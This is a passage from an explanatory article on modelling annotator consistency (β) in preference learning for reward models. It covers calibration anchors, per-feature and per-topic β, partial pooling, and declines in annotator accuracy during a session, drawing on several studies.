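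Anchors can help distinguish close calls from hidden differences if some contain flaws that are hard to see. A developer could insert a subtle factual error into one answer and an obvious one into another, choosing errors that reduce the reward equally. If annotators catch the obvious error 90% of the time and the subtle one 55% of the time, β is lower for subtle errors.

Response times may also help. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One choice carried 0.33 bits about the signed gap, but only 0.0001 bits about its size. People took 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the widest gaps, and response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. That is still little information per answer, and the bars had no hidden flaws for people to miss. An annotator who overlooks a factual error might answer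 quickly, as if the comparison were easy.

### A consistency value for each feature

*Asking Smarter Questions*, the October 2026 robotics paper, models attention more finely by giving each feature its own β in each question. If w_l is the weight on feature l, the probability of choosing A over B is

σ(Σ_l β_l w_l [φ_l(A) − φ_l(B)]).

A β_l of zero means the person ignores feature l when answering. The robot sets these values instead of estimating them. Ordinary comparisons couldn't reveal them because β_l and w_l appear only as a product. As a result, a feature that people rarely notice looks like one they hardly care about.

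In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot starts with a person's demonstrations of a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop. It identifies the features the person neglected and discards what it inferred about them from the demonstrations. It then asks questions about those features and can tell the person to focus on them. When it does, it sets β_l to a positive constant for the neglected features and to zero for the rest.

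In simulations, correcting the robot's starting belief improved reward over standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. Adding instructions about where to focus was less reliable. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance peaked early and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how that feature should trade off against the others.

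Twelve people then tried the old and corrected beliefs, each with and without instructions. They answered ten questions in each of two tasks per combination. Correcting the belief and adding instructions each significantly improved the learned reward, and the instructions also reduced the workload. However, the researchers had told participants the task's objectives and given the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when the robot's diagnosis is wrong.

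It also didn't test directly whether people ignored the other features as instructed, and one participant said they liked balancing the features themselves. Suppose the named feature favours A by 1.2 units of reward and another favours B by 1.6. With β = 1, someone who weighs both features picks A 40% of the time, while the robot predicts 77%. The robot would then underestimate how much the named feature matters to this person.

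### One number or one per topic

A less detailed model lets β vary by topic. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) gave four simulated annotators different specialities, so that each annotator's β depended on the question. Sending each question to the annotator with the highest β for it, rather than to one chosen at random, raised the final reward from 259 to 890 in a walking task. In a pole-balancing task, the reward rose from 396 to 756, but the five runs varied so much that this gain is uncertain. The learner was also given every β in advance.

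Comparisons between clips from different specialities were unreliable no matter who answered. Asking only about similar clips avoided this problem but lowered the reward in the pole-balancing task to 580, possibly because similar clips are often uninformative. For chatbots, comparisons could be similarly unreliable when a question needs both medical and legal knowledge.

The main argument for a single β is that most annotators answer too few questions to support separate estimates for each topic. With 44 ideal calibration questions, the standard error of log β is 0.23 for one overall estimate, but 0.45 for each of four topics with 11 questions each. Separate estimates are then more accurate only if the annotator's β typically varies between topics by a factor of about 1.6 or more.

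Reliability estimates can be misleading when annotators have labelled few items. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated the reliability of each annotator in MultiPref and found an average of 0.646. A few annotators scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled so few items that their estimates were unstable. Splitting their answers by topic would have made the estimates even less stable.

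A single β can hide a serious weakness on one topic. If Carla has β = 2 on medicine and 0.5 on law, fitting one β to equal numbers of anchors from each topic, all with a gap of 1, gives 1.1. The learner would then give her legal answers about twice as much weight as it should.

Partial pooling is a reasonable compromise. If log β varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.3, the shrunken estimate puts about 30% of its weight on the 11 answers on a topic and the rest on the annotator's overall level. *E³mo-Bench* uses a related approach, with a prior on a separate reliability for each annotator, emotional perspective and rating scale.

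### Changes during a session

Large changes within a session seem to be rare, at least in simple tasks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 small images. Only 18 lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves. If everyone had a constant accuracy of 95%, chance would produce only one or two such falls, so most of the 18 were probably real. Nine of the 18 passed the attention checks.

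The declines varied from person to person. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then got much worse. Another fell to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120, then recovered. A third improved, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, and then declined. Harder work may produce larger changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

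A calibration test at the start would miss all these declines. Suppose an annotator works carefully for 120 comparisons and guesses on the next 80. If the learner spreads 13 easy anchors evenly over the session, about five fall in the last 80 questions, and the annotator has a 97% chance of answering at least one of them wrong. A lapse lasting 20 questions would contain only one or two anchors, so the learner could easily miss it.

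Ordinary answers can also provide warning signs. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured how often three annotators gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in later batches, and for two of the annotators, long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. In comparisons with randomly ordered answers, unusually long runs of "left" or "right" could reveal the same habit, but they would not reveal an annotator who guesses randomly.

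The direction of changed answers helps separate noise from a shift in standards. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples from research papers, including 80 hidden repeats each. One gave the same label on 61 repeats, with three changes into the category "annoying" and four out of it, the balance that noise would produce. The other gave the same label on 67, but called 10.0% of one group of examples annoying in the second batch, up from 5.6% in the first. The rate was flat within each batch, so this annotator's standard may have changed between labelling days.

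If all annotators' standards shift in the same direction, comparing annotators with one another won't reveal it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful working conditions could cause such a shift, for instance if people exposed to distressing material began to reward different kinds of answer. Averaging over more annotators wouldn't remove this bias. The paper includes a plan for testing the hypothesis but doesn't measure the effect. A developer could look for the shift by giving the same hidden comparisons to annotators before, during and after a stressful assignment, alongside a group doing less stressful work.
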